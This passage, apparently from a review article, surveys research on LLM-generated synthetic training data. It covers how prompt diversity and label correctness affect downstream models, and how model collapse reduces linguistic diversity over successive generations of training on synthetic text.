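
AttrPrompt's filter shows that correctness matters as well as variety. ChatGPT had suggested subtopics for each news category, but some fit more than one. The effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, for example, could belong to either "economy" or "international business". Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT identify these ambiguous subtopics and removed them. Removing them can only have reduced the variety of the prompts, yet this step accounted for 22% to 47% of AttrPrompt's improvement over the plain prompt.

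In another of their comparisons, more variety helped more than reducing the effect of wrong labels. SuperGen, an existing method, makes training less sensitive to wrongly labelled texts. With plain prompts, it raised the F1 score on news only from 76.2% to 76.8%. With AttrPrompt instead of plain prompts, SuperGen reached 82.6%. Which of the two problems matters more probably depends on the task. In the yes-or-no questions about passages discussed earlier, the most varied prompts produced the worst training data because the wording gave away the answers.

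*OptimSyn* found that synthetic and real texts with similar embeddings sometimes had very different effects on a model's performance. A corpus that matches real text on an embedding measure may therefore still be poor training data. The paper estimates each synthetic text's contribution to performance from the gradients, the changes to the weights that the text would cause in training.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, made seven datasets of increasing diversity for each of two tasks. For questions about long documents, they lowered diversity by replacing some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For five-sentence stories, they varied the number of topics used across the prompts. They fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each dataset of about 30,000 samples. Loss on real test data (lower is better) generally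 fell as diversity rose, but training on real data always gave better results.

In the story task, training on real data gave a lower loss than training on synthetic data, even when the synthetic set had a larger share of distinct five-word sequences. The divergence of the synthetic stories from the real ones was 2.5 for the least diverse set and 3.0 for the most diverse, while for the questions it never exceeded about 0.01. Some of the added variety therefore seems to have come from stories unlike those in the test. The loss also rises with any difference in style, so it doesn't show that the synthetic stories were worse as stories.

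Zhu and colleagues conclude that moderate diversity can work better than high diversity. Their evidence comes mainly from tests in which they added synthetic samples to about 2,200 real question-and-answer samples. The synthetic samples helped, and the less diverse ones helped more, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model. In another test, with datasets of different sizes, the 124-million-parameter model did worse as the questions became more diverse, while the 1-billion-parameter model first improved and then declined. Small models may have trouble fitting very varied data. But Zhu and colleagues also report that more diversity helped on both tasks in their main experiment, so the results are too inconsistent to establish a best level of diversity.

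Narrow data may be enough for a narrow task. In *Case2Code*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reconstruct programs from examples of their inputs and outputs, wording the request in either one way or about ten. The number of wordings had little effect on this task, but the model trained on varied wordings did markedly better on other programming tests. A developer who needs a model for only one format could therefore use a single wording.

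In this experiment, the wordings were part of the downstream model's training data, and the generator never received them. Shao and colleagues therefore provide evidence that varied training data help a model generalise, but not that varying the generator's prompt would have the same effect.

### Training generation after generation

All these experiments stop after one round of training on synthetic text, whereas model collapse develops over many rounds. Shumailov and colleagues first described it in 2023. According to Zhu and colleagues, only the first model in those experiments learned from real text.

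Rare content can disappear by chance even if every model reproduces the proportions in its data perfectly. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 real letters are about recalls, and each generation consists of 1,000 new letters drawn at random in the same proportions as the previous generation. If one generation has no recall letters, later generations will have none either, so the chance that they have disappeared rises from about 18% after ten synthetic generations to about 68% after fifty.

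*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* measured what happens to language over six generations. It fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on human-written news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories. The model then generated a synthetic dataset of the same size, on which the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M, and so on. The table shows the percentage of distinct three-word sequences and a score for the variety of sentence structures:

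| Text | News, words | Abstracts, words | Stories, words | News, syntax | Abstracts, syntax | Stories, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.1 | 75.0 | 70.6 | 3.17 | 4.52 | 4.84 |
| First model | 68.5 | 48.3 | 44.2 | 1.65 | 3.80 | 4.23 |
| Sixth model | 49.2 | 29.5 | 38.6 | 0.82 | 4.10 | 1.96 |

Diversity of meaning changed much less. It was 43.7 for stories written by people, 41.4 for the first model's stories and 42.5 for the sixth's. The study suggests that the main problem with content was a loss of coherence. A common feature can also take over. Real scientific abstracts often include a link to code or data, and after a few generations, the models filled their abstracts with such links.

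The study's conclusion that diversity fell fastest in stories, the most creative task, holds for syntax but not for wording. Between the first and sixth models, the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by 13% in stories, 28% in news and 39% in abstracts. Most of the decline in the stories' variety of wording had already occurred in the first model, which was trained only on human text.

The sampling settings probably contributed to the losses. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 for stories, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.3 for news, with stricter cut-offs for unlikely tokens at the lower temperatures. Each generation therefore learned from a sharpened version of the previous model's distribution. Because the settings differed between tasks, the comparison between tasks is unreliable.

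The researchers then added new human-written stories, which made up about a fifth of the training data in each generation. This slowed the decline only slightly. The decline was faster when they discarded the 20% of synthetic stories that a grammar model rated least acceptable, probably because such filters favour common ways of writing.

In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers can avoid collapse by adding each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it. Zhu and colleagues report that Dey and Donoho later supported this conclusion with a more general theory. With this method, the ten letters about recalls in the earlier example would stay in the training data permanently.

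Keeping the real data doesn't prevent the output from narrowing. If every generator sharpens its distribution with γ = 2, it produces almost no letters about recalls. After one real batch and nine synthetic ones of equal size, letters about recalls make up about 0.1% of the accumulated data, and the next generator will write about recalls even less often. Real data protect rare content best when they remain a substantial part of the mix and the generator doesn't sharpen the proportions.

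Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. According to Zhu and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found in 2024 that even 1% can lead to collapse. In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, replacing 10% of the real data with synthetic data raised the loss. But replacing real data is different from adding to it, and a higher loss after one round does not mean that rare content will disappear over many rounds. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* notes that researchers define model collapse inconsistently, which makes some of these results hard to compare.

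Feng and colleagues propose checking synthetic data before training to prevent collapse. The grammar filter experiment suggests that the type of check matters. Checking for wrong answers or mislabelled texts can remove errors without favouring typical writing, but checking how natural a text sounds may discard the rare texts most needed in the corpus.
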